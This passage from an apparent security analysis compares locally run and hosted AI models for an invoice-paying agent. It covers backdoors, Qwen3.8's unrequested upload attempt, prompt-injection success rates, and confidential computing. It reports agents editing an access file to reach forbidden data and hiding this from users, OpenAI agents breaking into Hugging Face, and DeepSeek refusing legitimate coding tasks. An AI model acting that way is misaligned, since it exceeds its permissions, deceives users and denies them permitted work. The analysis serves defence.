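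This result applies to testers who can only submit inputs and read outputs. Someone with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors stay hidden from a tester who has all the weights, but only for certain simple kinds of model. These models begin with randomly chosen features, which the attacker secretly draws from a slightly different distribution. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

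The first result applies to language models in principle, since it works for any function that can include a signature check. Ordinary poisoned data is very unlikely to teach a model to verify signatures, so the attacker would have to build the check into the weights. Draguns and colleagues (2024) took a step toward this in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. They built cryptographic checks out of the components of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so that even a defender with the weights could not work out an input that triggers the backdoor. A defender might still notice something strange in the weights.

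The second result doesn't cover large language models, which developers train very differently. No one has proved that a backdoor in such a model can be indistinguishable from normal weights, or that a good enough inspection would always find one.

A signature is also an awkward trigger because the attacker has to get a long, exact string into the agent's input, perhaps in an email. The proof doesn't help the attacker once the backdoor fires, because the model still has to return a tool call, which a monitor can inspect like any other.

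### What each user can inspect

| Check | Local weights | Remote API |
|---|---|---|
| Run test prompts and output loops | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect tool calls before they run | Yes | Yes |
| Probe at high temperature | Yes | Only if the provider allows such settings |
| Search for triggers using attention or activations | Yes | No |
| Compare the weights with a clean original | If one exists | No |

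An API customer can still use the runtime monitor, which had the best results against *SilentCall*, because the tool calls arrive on the customer's own machine. The signature result is more discouraging for this customer because they can only submit inputs.

The owner of local weights can do more to detect a backdoor, but most of these methods are research code that a small firm is unlikely to run. The monitor is the easiest to adopt. Its classifier takes about 29 milliseconds per call on an ordinary processor, although the judge needs more computing power. High-temperature probing also looks feasible on the graphics card that runs the model, once there is a reliable way to recognise bad calls.

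Owners of local weights can also share test results. If a university or security company scans a popular model and publishes the file's hash, every owner whose file matches can use the findings. But the scan also has to cover the compressed versions. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors* missed only one backdoored model, which was packaged for GGUF and Ollama.

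## Have widely used open-weight models been found to act against their users?

The backdoors in *SilentCall* and *Kerkoporta* worked, but researchers had planted them. The poisoned files that malspark found on Hugging Face were real attacks, made by strangers who had modified other people's models. Neither case shows whether a major developer's original release, which millions of people may run or build on, contains something that works against them.

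Many of the most popular open-weight models are Chinese. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* cites a Hugging Face report in which Chinese models made up 41% of the hub's downloads in the year before March 2026. The public case against these models rests mainly on an upload that one of them attempted and on studies claiming that several write worse code for certain users.

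### The upload attempt

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses and governments, published its report on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on October 26, 2026. Alibaba had released the open-weight model in August. By late October, users had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than three million times, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). The model has about 180 billion parameters, so running it requires a powerful machine.

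Cohere was testing the model on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives agents the work of a security analyst. The task was to write a rule for detecting a common attack, in which the program curl downloads a script into a temporary folder and the script then runs. The agent had a command line. As Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, describes it, the model did the following instead of writing the rule:

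1. It listed the files in a temporary folder.
2. It checked which file-transfer programs the machine had.
3. It read the DNS settings, which tell a computer where to look up internet addresses.
4. It tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked.

Just before this, the model had concluded in its written reasoning that it should reply briefly and call no tools. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) adds that the reasoning referred to an earlier exchange that had never happened. Cohere sees made-up exchanges like this in about 1% of Qwen3.8's first replies and could not link them to the upload.

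The request failed because the sandbox had no route to the internet. Even a successful upload would have revealed little, because the command sent a fixed string, without the file list or the DNS settings (Franzen, 2026, *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*).

Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model produced a correct rule when the researchers ran the same prompt again. Constantin reports Cohere's estimate that a company whose agents take 10 million steps a week could still see as many as 100 attempts in that time. An agent that calls its model 200 times a day would make 73,000 calls a year, which at this rate would produce less than one attempt on average. But the rate comes from Cohere's evaluations and may be quite different for other work. A tester would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an event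 this rare, by the sampling calculation in the previous section.

Cohere has a commercial interest in the story. It competes with Alibaba, and in its report it promotes its own models and asks governments whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on government computers. It has also announced that it will acquire AISLE, the company behind the Linux kernel demonstration in the previous section. But Cohere released the model's trace and a script for follow-up tests, so outsiders did not have to rely on its interpretation.

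### Where the upload was going

To find out what had set off the behaviour, Cohere's researchers wrote the beginning of the model's output themselves, a technique called prefilling. They used the start of the trace and an unfinished command, then sampled hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to contact an address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal credentials.

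When the researchers added the option that makes curl save a download to disk, the share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. A competent programmer would usually write an address there too, because the command needs one to download from. The choice of address is more informative. The share of continuations containing a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common of these hosts was a file proxy at Alibaba, a server that fetches files on a client's behalf.

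The security company Check Point then examined the upload in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Its researchers gave the model the recorded command up to the point where the destination would appear and let it finish the command 64 times. Wes reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026) that the model wrote 52 different host names, some of them invalid or apparently local. No single name can therefore have appeared more than 13 times, or in about 20% of the attempts.

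This is good evidence against a fixed destination. A backdoor like the one in *SilentCall* sends data to the same address every time, because the attacker has to collect it somewhere. The replay also kept the text that preceded the destination, so any trigger for a fixed address in that text should have produced the same address again.

But the replay cannot show how often the model starts an upload. The probability of an unrequested upload to a particular address is

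P(upload to that address) = P(the model starts an upload) × P(it chooses that address, once it has started)

Check Point's 64 replays measured only the second factor, because each began in the middle of the upload command. In another experiment, the company started from an earlier point in the trace. Changing the order in which the model checked for curl and wget, a similar program, affected how often it then wrote a curl network command. But that test also began after the model had started a tool call, so it doesn't show how often a fresh request for a detection rule leads to an upload. As Wes observes, the user hadn't asked for the upload, even though the model's choice of destination varied.

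The Beijing address may never have worked. When Franzen queried it after the report came out, Alibaba Cloud replied that no such storage bucket existed. The bucket may have existed during the test, and Cohere has not established who, if anyone, controlled it. Le Recul warns that if the bucket is missing, someone with no connection to Alibaba could register its name and receive whatever later copies of the model send there.

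### A habit from training

The leading explanation is that the model learned the behaviour in training. Developers train agents by having them attempt practice tasks in sandboxes and rewarding successful attempts. If Alibaba's sandboxes stored files in the company's own cloud or reached the web through its own proxy, writing the addresses of that cloud or proxy would have helped the model succeed. The model might then occasionally write similar addresses where they make no sense.

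Cohere lists this as one of two possibilities, alongside deliberate design. Adam Karvonen of the research group Truthful AI guessed on the day of the report that it was a training artifact. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) says that researchers quickly dismissed espionage and blamed messy training environments. One initial sceptic read the traces and found strong evidence that Qwen invents suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said the company's own models had also developed odd behaviours in training.

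Some security practitioners suggested instead that the model was testing the detection rule by imitating the attack. This explanation doesn't fit well, because the rule was meant to catch a script being downloaded and run, as Franzen notes, but the model uploaded a string.

Later tests support the training explanation, but they mostly concern a related behaviour. Qwen models sometimes request web pages through an Alibaba proxy that nobody has mentioned to them. The evaluation company Vals AI searched its records and found such requests from three Qwen3.8 models but none from the Qwen3.7 models. The invented addresses contained dates from a period when the newer models may have been undergoing reinforcement learning. Vals AI found no evidence of malicious contact with China.

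The security company Zenity repeated Cohere's prefilling and found the Alibaba address in 253 of 31,000 continuations (0.8%) by Qwen3.8-27B. Two Qwen3.6 models never produced it. Together, these results suggest that the behavior first appeared in the 3.8 generation. They don't rule out intent, since a developer could have planted it in that generation.

In the most informative experiment, described in the newsletter Forum AI, researchers ran Qwen3.8-27B 512 times in a sandbox and gave it a fake access-denied error for a web page. The model then tried the Alibaba proxy in 74 runs (14.5%), and its reasoning never mentioned Alibaba in those runs. It had planned to try a cached copy of the page in about 30 of the 74 and a mirror in about 30. The researchers identified neurons involved in the behaviour. Switching them off during the reasoning made no clear difference, but switching them off while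 the model wrote the address stopped the proxy requests completely.

So the model seems to have planned something fairly sensible, such as finding another copy of the page, and filled in the address from memory. None of the 74 addresses contained any part of the address the user wanted, so the requests were useless for spying on what the agent was reading. In 47 runs, the model sent the page's full address to Jina, an outside company's public page-fetching service, usually after naming the service in its reasoning. Someone who monitored only for Chinese servers would have missed these requests, which revealed more than the others.

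The proxy requests put the user at some risk because each one gives the host the user's network address and the time of the request. A host that answered could also send the agent hostile text, which the next section covers.

An independent sandbox test found no uploads in 170 runs, but a test that small would probably miss an event that Cohere found in fewer than one call in 100,000.

Alibaba had not explained the behaviour by the end of October. It did not answer questions from VentureBeat or The Register, and AsiaOne could not reach it outside business hours (*Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, 2026). Alibaba could settle much of the question by checking whether the addresses occur in its training environments, though outsiders would have to trust its answer unless it published the records.

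Wes separates the accusation against Qwen into four claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model attempted an upload nobody requested | Cohere's published trace | Well supported, for one run |
| The upload had a set destination | 52 host names in 64 replays | Probably false |
| Data left the machine | The sandbox had no route out | False in this test |
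| Someone intended it | No direct evidence | Unproven, and less likely than a training habit |

People who write headlines about Qwen leaking data to China assume all four. The first alone justifies restricting the agent's network access, because a careless upload of a password does as much damage as a deliberate one.

Intent looks unlikely, partly because this would have been a poor attack. An attacker would want the model to send something valuable to an address they control, but this model sent a placeholder to an address that apparently didn't exist. A cautious attacker might test the connection first, but the test would also need a reliable destination.

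### Less secure code for certain users

A model can also harm its user by writing insecure code, without making any suspicious network requests. In November 2025 the US security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote worse code when its instructions mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

CrowdStrike ran the weights on its own machines, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not affect the results. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in context, such as the region or organisation the program was for, and tried each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. It gave the same requests to Western models for comparison.

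Without added context, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable. The figure rose to 27.2% when the instructions said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike described in relative terms as almost 50%.

The word "Tibet" probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The 19% baseline had no context, so part of the rise could come from asking for an industrial control system. A better comparison would be the same kind of system in another region. With 250 programs per variation, chance alone could also shift the rate by about five percentage points either way. An eight-point difference would be convincing if the researchers had tested only Tibet, but they tested 121 variations, so the most striking result is likely to overstate the real effect.

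DeepSeek-R1's refusals are harder to explain away. In CrowdStrike's tests, it refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in about 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always complied. It often planned the whole program in its reasoning before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the weights without outside filters, so the refusals must have come from the model. In this case, at least, political training had affected ordinary programming work.

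CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content had given certain words negative associations, which affected the code it wrote. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Researchers have seen similar side effects in other models and call them emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow behaviour changes how a model acts in unrelated tasks. A side effect of this kind seems more plausible than sabotage, because a saboteur would want flaws that are reliable and easy to find again, and an 8-point increase in assorted mistakes provides neither.

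For most programmers, the baseline rate of vulnerable code is a bigger problem than the increase on sensitive subjects. About 19 of every 100 programs for the Tibetan control system would have been vulnerable even if the prompt hadn't mentioned Tibet. Someone who reviews code only when it concerns a sensitive subject would miss most of the flaws.

The second study, from the US consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton, became public in June 2026. According to the OECD's summary, *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns*, the study found that four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5) wrote significantly more vulnerable code when the prompt presented the user as working for the US government. If the finding is correct, it matters more than the DeepSeek result, because it involves models from several developers and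 users whom a hostile state would plausibly target.

The OECD's summary gives no effect sizes or control conditions, and it notes that some experts question the method. "Significantly" may mean only that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, which can be true of even a tiny difference in a large sample. Mentioning the government in a request might also lead any model to write a longer program, with more places for mistakes.

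To separate targeting from such effects, researchers need to compare the change in Chinese models with the change in others. Let v be the share of programs with a serious flaw. The relevant quantity is

(v for US government users − v for neutral users) in Chinese models − (the same difference) in other models

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rate rises from 20% to 26% in the Chinese models and from 15% to 20% in American ones. Only one percentage point of the six would be specific to the Chinese models. The researchers should also test other kinds of user, such as the French or Brazilian government, to see whether the models do worse only for the United States. Even a clear difference could come from either design or training data. As reported, the study gives US agencies a reason to test these models on their own code, but it is not good evidence of sabotage.

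### Unrequested actions by closed models

Closed models also do things nobody asked for. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed such actions by their own models in October 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, apparently while looking for solutions to a test. The open-weight model Kimi K3 got past the limits of its security test in August, but Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) notes that it did not try to hack anything afterwards and that the answers were freely available online.

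These cases make it harder to treat a network request the user didn't ask for as a sign of a foreign backdoor. Hardly anyone suggests that OpenAI planted the behaviour that led its agents into Hugging Face. The more natural explanation is that developers reward agents for finishing tasks, and the agents learn to get around obstacles in ways they didn't intend. An upload by a Chinese model should be explained the same way unless there is evidence of something more.

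The reported incidents don't show which kind of model is safer, because their numbers aren't comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI can search records from very many sessions, while nobody has the records of everyone who runs Qwen at home. Cohere noticed the upload only because it was logging blocked requests, so an ordinary user might have seen nothing.

Open weights make an incident easier to investigate. Check Point published its replay three days after Cohere's report, and Forum AI could switch off individual neurons, which outsiders could not have done with a closed model.

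### Deliberate backdoors in major releases

No public evidence shows that a major developer has deliberately put a backdoor in an open-weight release. The Qwen upload and the DeepSeek results both have plausible innocent explanations, and neither resembles the reliable backdoors that researchers build. The evidence does show that popular models can take actions their users did not request, and that political training can make a model less useful for legitimate work.

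The absence of a proven case is fairly strong evidence against a crude backdoor, one that is triggered by common words or often contacts the same server. These models have been downloaded millions of times, so somebody would probably have recorded it. The absence of a proven case is much weaker evidence against a backdoor triggered by input that only one company or ministry would ever produce.

Willison (2025), in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, argues that without access to the training data, nobody can conclusively rule out that an open-weight model would add backdoors to the code it generates. Willison was commenting on Chinese models, but the argument applies equally to American models released without their training data.

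A publisher that planted a backdoor in an open-weight model would risk being caught even years later, because anyone who kept a copy could find the backdoor with better tools. An API provider can replace its model overnight, and its customers will have no copy to examine.

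## Do locally run models resist hostile content less well than remote ones?

Running a model locally does not address prompt injection, because even a trustworthy model on a private machine can follow a stranger's instructions. The invoice agent has to read whatever arrives in the firm's mailbox, and a fraudulent invoice contains the same words wherever the model runs. However, running locally usually means using a different model, and some models are much easier to fool than others.

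The weakness arises because the chat template puts everything into a single stream of tokens. Only special markers separate the user's request from the contents of emails and files, as Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions inside the markers for tool results, but nothing in the model's design prevents it from following them.

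*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing can put an upper bound on how often a model follows hidden instructions but cannot show that it never will. If a model ignores them in all of n tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, or about 3% after 100 tests.

### Open and closed models under attack

*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model run locally, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, called through its API, under attack on the AgentDojo tasks. A standard hidden instruction, tried once, worked in 10.4% of scenarios against Qwen and 4.1% against Haiku.

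An attacking program then rewrote the instruction after each failure, up to 601 times per scenario. It succeeded in 68.2% of the scenarios against Qwen but in only 6 of 97 (6.2%) against Haiku, two more than the standard instruction had. A second attacking program, trained in advance, succeeded in 84.1% of the Qwen scenarios within 41 attempts but in only 5 of Haiku's 97 within 100. The standard instruction succeeded about 2.5 times as often against Qwen as against Haiku, and the first attacking program succeeded 11 times as often.

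These conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the user's exact task and learned whether each attempt had worked. The program that rewrote the instructions also ran on Qwen3.6-35B, which may have made it better at fooling that model. Six successes in 97 scenarios are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 13%, but even at 13%, Haiku would still be far more resistant. Damianakis and Psounis did not attack the strongest closed models.

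Many tests use hidden instructions that have nothing to do with the user's task. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions that ask for something close to the right action, such as raising a recurring payment from 50 to 51. A thief targeting the invoice agent would do much the same, changing only the account number so that the payment otherwise looked normal. The table shows how often at least one of three prepared instructions worked on AgentDojo.

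| Model | Weights | Unrelated goal | Slightly wrong action | Harmful action related to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Closed | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | Open | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
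| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |

Two closed models did best against slightly wrong actions, but another, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than DeepSeek and much worse than Kimi K3. The researchers turned off reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek, so both might do better in normal use. They reached every model except Meta-SecAlign through its developer's API, so the results compare the models themselves, and a downloaded copy might behave somewhat differently.

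Human attackers produced a similarly mixed ranking in a public competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 open and closed models. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also concealed it. Every model failed at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. Even a 0.5% rate is a problem if the attacker can keep sending emails. If the attempts were independent, 100 of them would have a 39% chance of at least one success.

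The gap is widest for small, older models. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), instructions hidden in documents succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. But the rate for GPT-4o, an older closed model, was 55.8%, so age and training probably explain part of the gap. The test did not involve tools.

An agent can resist an attack and still fail to do its job. If the invoice agent stops work whenever it sees something suspicious, it prevents the theft but may not pay the supplier. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 8.4% of the time, but its task completion fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when hostile text was present. Completion by the open model Gemma-3-27B fell less, from 72.5% to 60.2%. Attacks again succeeded most often against closed models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (41.9%)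 and GPT-4o-mini (33.8%).

### OpenClaw with different models

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested how far OpenClaw's security depends on its model by running the same 47 attack scenarios with six models and no added defences. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a file containing a hidden instruction to send the computer's environment variables to an attacker.

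| Model | Weights | Scenarios blocked | Hidden instruction in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 83.0% | Refused |
| Qwen3 Max | Closed | 68.1% | Refused |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Closed | 48.9% | Mixed results |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 27.7% | Executed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 23.4% | Executed |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 17.0% | Executed |

Changing the model while keeping OpenClaw the same raised the share of blocked attacks from 17% to 83%. The overall scores measure more than resistance to prompt injection, because in many scenarios the user's own message asked for something dangerous. The last column concerns injection but covers only one scenario. Kimi and Gemini differ by two scenarios, which could easily be chance.

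Results for open models differed between two other studies of OpenClaw. In the 205 test cases of *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), the open Kimi K2.5 had the higher attack success rate in more categories than the closed GPT-5.4 mini did. In *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), injection compromised the agent in 37% of runs with the closed GPT-5.2, 35% with the open Llama-4-Maverick and 31% with the open DeepSeek-R1.

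OpenClaw's documentation page *Local models* advises users to download the largest version of a model available and avoid small or heavily compressed ones. It also reminds them that local models lack hosted providers' safety filters. In May 2026, the page warned that small or aggressively compressed models "leak safety". OpenClaw also recommends strong, modern models for agents that respond automatically to incoming mail, as the invoice agent does.

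### What makes a model resistant?

**Size.** When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 to write and refine injections, the attacks succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B and about 5% against GPT-5. But these models differ in developer and training as well as size. None of the studies above isolated the effect of size by comparing several sizes of one model with the same training. Size alone does not make a model resistant, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large model, blocked few attacks in Shan's test.

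Very small models can seem resistant because they are unable to carry out the attacker's instruction, a point *ASPI* (2026) makes about weak models in general. In the experiment by Baig and colleagues, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters followed neither of two hostile instructions, but in one trial it made no tool call at all. With only two trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 66%.

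Researchers can partly correct for differences in capability by giving each model the attacker's task as an ordinary request, as AgentDojo does. If a model can complete 20% of the attacker's tasks when asked openly, and attacks on it succeed 10% of the time, it followed the attacker in about half the cases where it could have. For a model that can complete 90% of the tasks and has the same attack success rate, the share is about a ninth.

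The evidence that ordinary compression makes a model easier to hijack is thin. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) tested a related ability, recovering from temporary tool failures, in 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models. Depending on the prompt, the 8-bit version of Llama did between 0 and 20.2 percentage points better than the 4-bit version, while the 8-bit version of Qwen did anywhere from 50 points worse to 35 points better.

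The scoring rules mattered as much as the compression. Under one prompt, 8-bit Llama led by 28.3 points when the test accepted slightly malformed output, but trailed by 15 when the test rejected it. These results therefore neither confirm nor refute OpenClaw's advice on compression, though the advice is a reasonable precaution. An owner can test the compressed file on their own tasks, including some with hidden instructions.

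Safety training probably explains much of the difference in resistance between models of similar ability, and local users get its benefits because they are part of the weights. But training against familiar attacks doesn't necessarily protect against others. Meta-SecAlign-70B is an open-weight model trained specifically to resist injection. In Gong's tests without tools, hidden instructions with unrelated goals worked on it only 3.2% of the time, while instructions to make the answer slightly wrong worked 36.7% of the time.

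A provider may run classifiers around a hosted model to block suspicious content, and these don't come with downloaded weights. The owner of a local model can install a filter, but determined attackers often get past such defences. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of twelve defences, most of which stopped nearly all attacks according to their original evaluations. Once attackers adapted to them, attacks on most of the twelve succeeded more than 90% of the time.

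### The US government's evaluations

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reported that DeepSeek's models were far more susceptible to agent hijacking than leading American ones. That result is now out of date, and newer open models have done better.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, as a local user would. It first tried 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none hijacked the model.

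CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more attempts than the other open models tested, but fewer than the closed American models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so the ranking is tentative.

CAISI tested the closed models with their providers' filters on and the open models with no added filters. That comparison is fair for someone choosing between a hosted service and a plain download, but it doesn't show whether the closed models' advantage comes from their weights or their filters. To find out, CAISI would have to test the same closed model with its filters on and off.

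### Rehearsing attacks on a downloaded copy

Anyone can download the open-weight model a firm uses and practise attacks on it. A thief who learns which model the invoice agent runs on could set up a mock mailbox and payment form, try hundreds of versions of an invoice, and send the firm only the one that worked. No provider would see the failed attempts or close the thief's account.

An attempt with *AutoPI* takes about 0.6 seconds of GPU time, so an attacker could practise all 601 attempts at one scenario in about six minutes. The firm's careful version control may help the attacker, because an attack that works on one copy of the weights is likely to keep working until the firm changes its model. Practice predicts the real result less accurately if the firm's runtime, system prompt or compression differs from the attacker's.

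Inspecting the weights seems to help an attacker less than having unlimited attempts. Hofer and colleagues compared two ways of refining attacks on Qwen3-4B. The first, which used the weights to calculate which changes to the text would push the model towards the attacker's goal, succeeded 24.1% of the time. The second, which rewrote the text based only on the agent's responses, succeeded 45.2% of the time. An attacker can also use the second method on a hosted model, but has to pay for the requests and risks being noticed.

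Attacks developed on small open models have not worked well on the best closed ones. Hofer and colleagues developed attacks using open weights, but these failed to transfer to GPT-5. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on an open Qwen model but on no closed model. They selected the attacks for that reason, so the number doesn't show how often transfer fails.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat more resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but attacks that beat less resistant models were not particularly likely to work on more resistant ones. An attack developed against a hosted model can therefore also work on a less resistant local one.

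Attacks developed on open models can also work on closed ones. Shan and colleagues note that in 2023, researchers used open models to develop text that made commercial chatbots give forbidden answers. Hijacking an agent is harder because the model has to make a working tool call.

### Hardware and ability

A firm may have to choose between a local model it can afford to run and a more capable remote one. The table gives examples of models that different machines can run.

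| Machine | Model | Suitability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer with at least 8 GiB of memory | The smallest that OpenClaw installs | May answer a short prompt but fail at agent work | OpenClaw |
| Workstation with one 24 GB graphics card | Models that fit the card | Lighter prompts, with longer waits | OpenClaw, May 2026 |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark, a small desktop computer | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to 72.5 or 78.9 GB | Runs, but in a heavily compressed form | Willison |
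| Two top-specification Mac Studios, or about $30,000 of graphics hardware | Larger models | Comfortable for agent work | OpenClaw, May 2026 |
| Server with NVIDIA H200, B200 or B300 processors | GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per weight | Close to the best open-weight performance in mid-2026 | CAISI |

Even a server-class open model trails the best remote ones. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from the previous December. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 89.6%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. The private test may measure ability better, since models can encounter public problems during training.

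Neither test involves operating a screen, so they only roughly indicate how well the invoice agent would find the right field on a payment form. Screen work also requires a model that accepts images, and each screenshot takes up part of its context window. OpenClaw offers a reduced mode for local models that struggle, but it removes some tools, including the browser, which the invoice agent needs to pay anyone.

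Better software around the model can make up some of the difference. *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (Frigo, Saladino et al., 2026) tested ten models on questions about computer networks and compared four ways of organising the work. In one, ordinary code picked out the relevant files and the model only interpreted them. The right design raised the accuracy of an open model with 14 billion parameters from 43% to 88%, about the same as much larger remote models. The models only answered questions, though, and did not change anything on the networks.

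### Harm without an attacker

A less capable model can lose the firm's money even without hostile content, because small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will complete a 50-step task without error about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, it will do so about 95% of the time.

The most obvious errors are often the least harmful. Some local models write a tool call as ordinary text or in the wrong format, and OpenClaw usually does not execute it. A misread digit in an account number is worse because the call is still valid, and the bank may send the money to a stranger, as it might if a thief had changed the digit.

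*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* reports unsafe outcomes in 7% to 10% of OpenClaw test runs even without an injection, and attributes them to ordinary operating errors. An owner who counts only successful attacks will miss these errors.

More capable models make fewer simple mistakes, but they can also find ways around restrictions. Baig and colleagues gave agents access to booking data for several hotels but assigned them to work on one. In 41 trials, a user asked for a comparison with another hotel, a request that sounded like normal business. The agents fetched the other hotel's data in 26 of those trials.

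The researchers then removed the tool's option to choose a hotel. In 12 of 56 trials, the agent got the other hotel's data anyway, by editing or replacing the file that recorded which hotel it could see. None of these agents told the user what it had done. Eleven ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one on GPT-5.4 mini. The two small local models in the experiment had no command line, so they could not have changed the file.

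## Can a remote model be used without trusting its provider?

An owner who needs a stronger model than their hardware can run usually has to let a provider read the agent's data. Confidential computing is meant to make that unnecessary. Ordinary encryption protects data on a network or a disk but, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* notes, not while a program is using it. Confidential computing runs the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the server's operating system never holds.

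On rented servers, the trusted execution environment (TEE) is usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Recent NVIDIA graphics processors have a matching mode, so a large model can run on them without leaving the protected area.

### From measurement to encrypted request

Suppose the invoice agent's owner wants to use a model on such a server. In a typical design, the exchange goes like this:

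1. The host starts a protected virtual machine and attaches a graphics processor in protected mode.
2. As the software loads, the processor computes a hash of it, known as the measurement.
3. The software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the protected machine.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and identifies the public key. The graphics processor signs a report about itself, and *C8s* (2026), a design for rented clusters, combines the two.
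5. The firm's computer checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers and that the measurement matches the published one for software the owner has decided to trust.
6. Only then does it encrypt the request with the public key and send it.

If the host loads a version that copies prompts to disk, the measurement won't match at step 5 and the firm's computer will send nothing. Routers and the host carry the traffic but cannot read it or change an account number in it.

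The attestation report has to be tied to the connection, because otherwise a host could show a genuine report from one machine and have the data sent to another. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of doing this, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The flaw affected real systems, including the one Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp.

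### What the user still has to trust

The user has to trust the chip makers, because anyone who obtains their signing keys can certify a fake machine. The user also has to trust the measured software. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe, and a program that sends every prompt to its author would still produce a valid report. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that the compiled program matches the published measurement. Most users will rely on an auditor for this.

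Cohere's *Security Model* lists what customers of its protected service depend on, including the processors and their firmware, an Intel service that checks the reports, and the software inside the virtual machine. Some of the firmware is closed-source, so outsiders cannot inspect it. The list excludes Cohere, but customers still depend on the company unless they have checked its code or trust someone who has.

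The host can still see when requests arrive and how large they are, and it can switch the machine off. These checks also don't cover how the model behaves. A report can show that a server loaded a particular model file, but not that the model will enter the right account number.

### Apple, Google and Cohere

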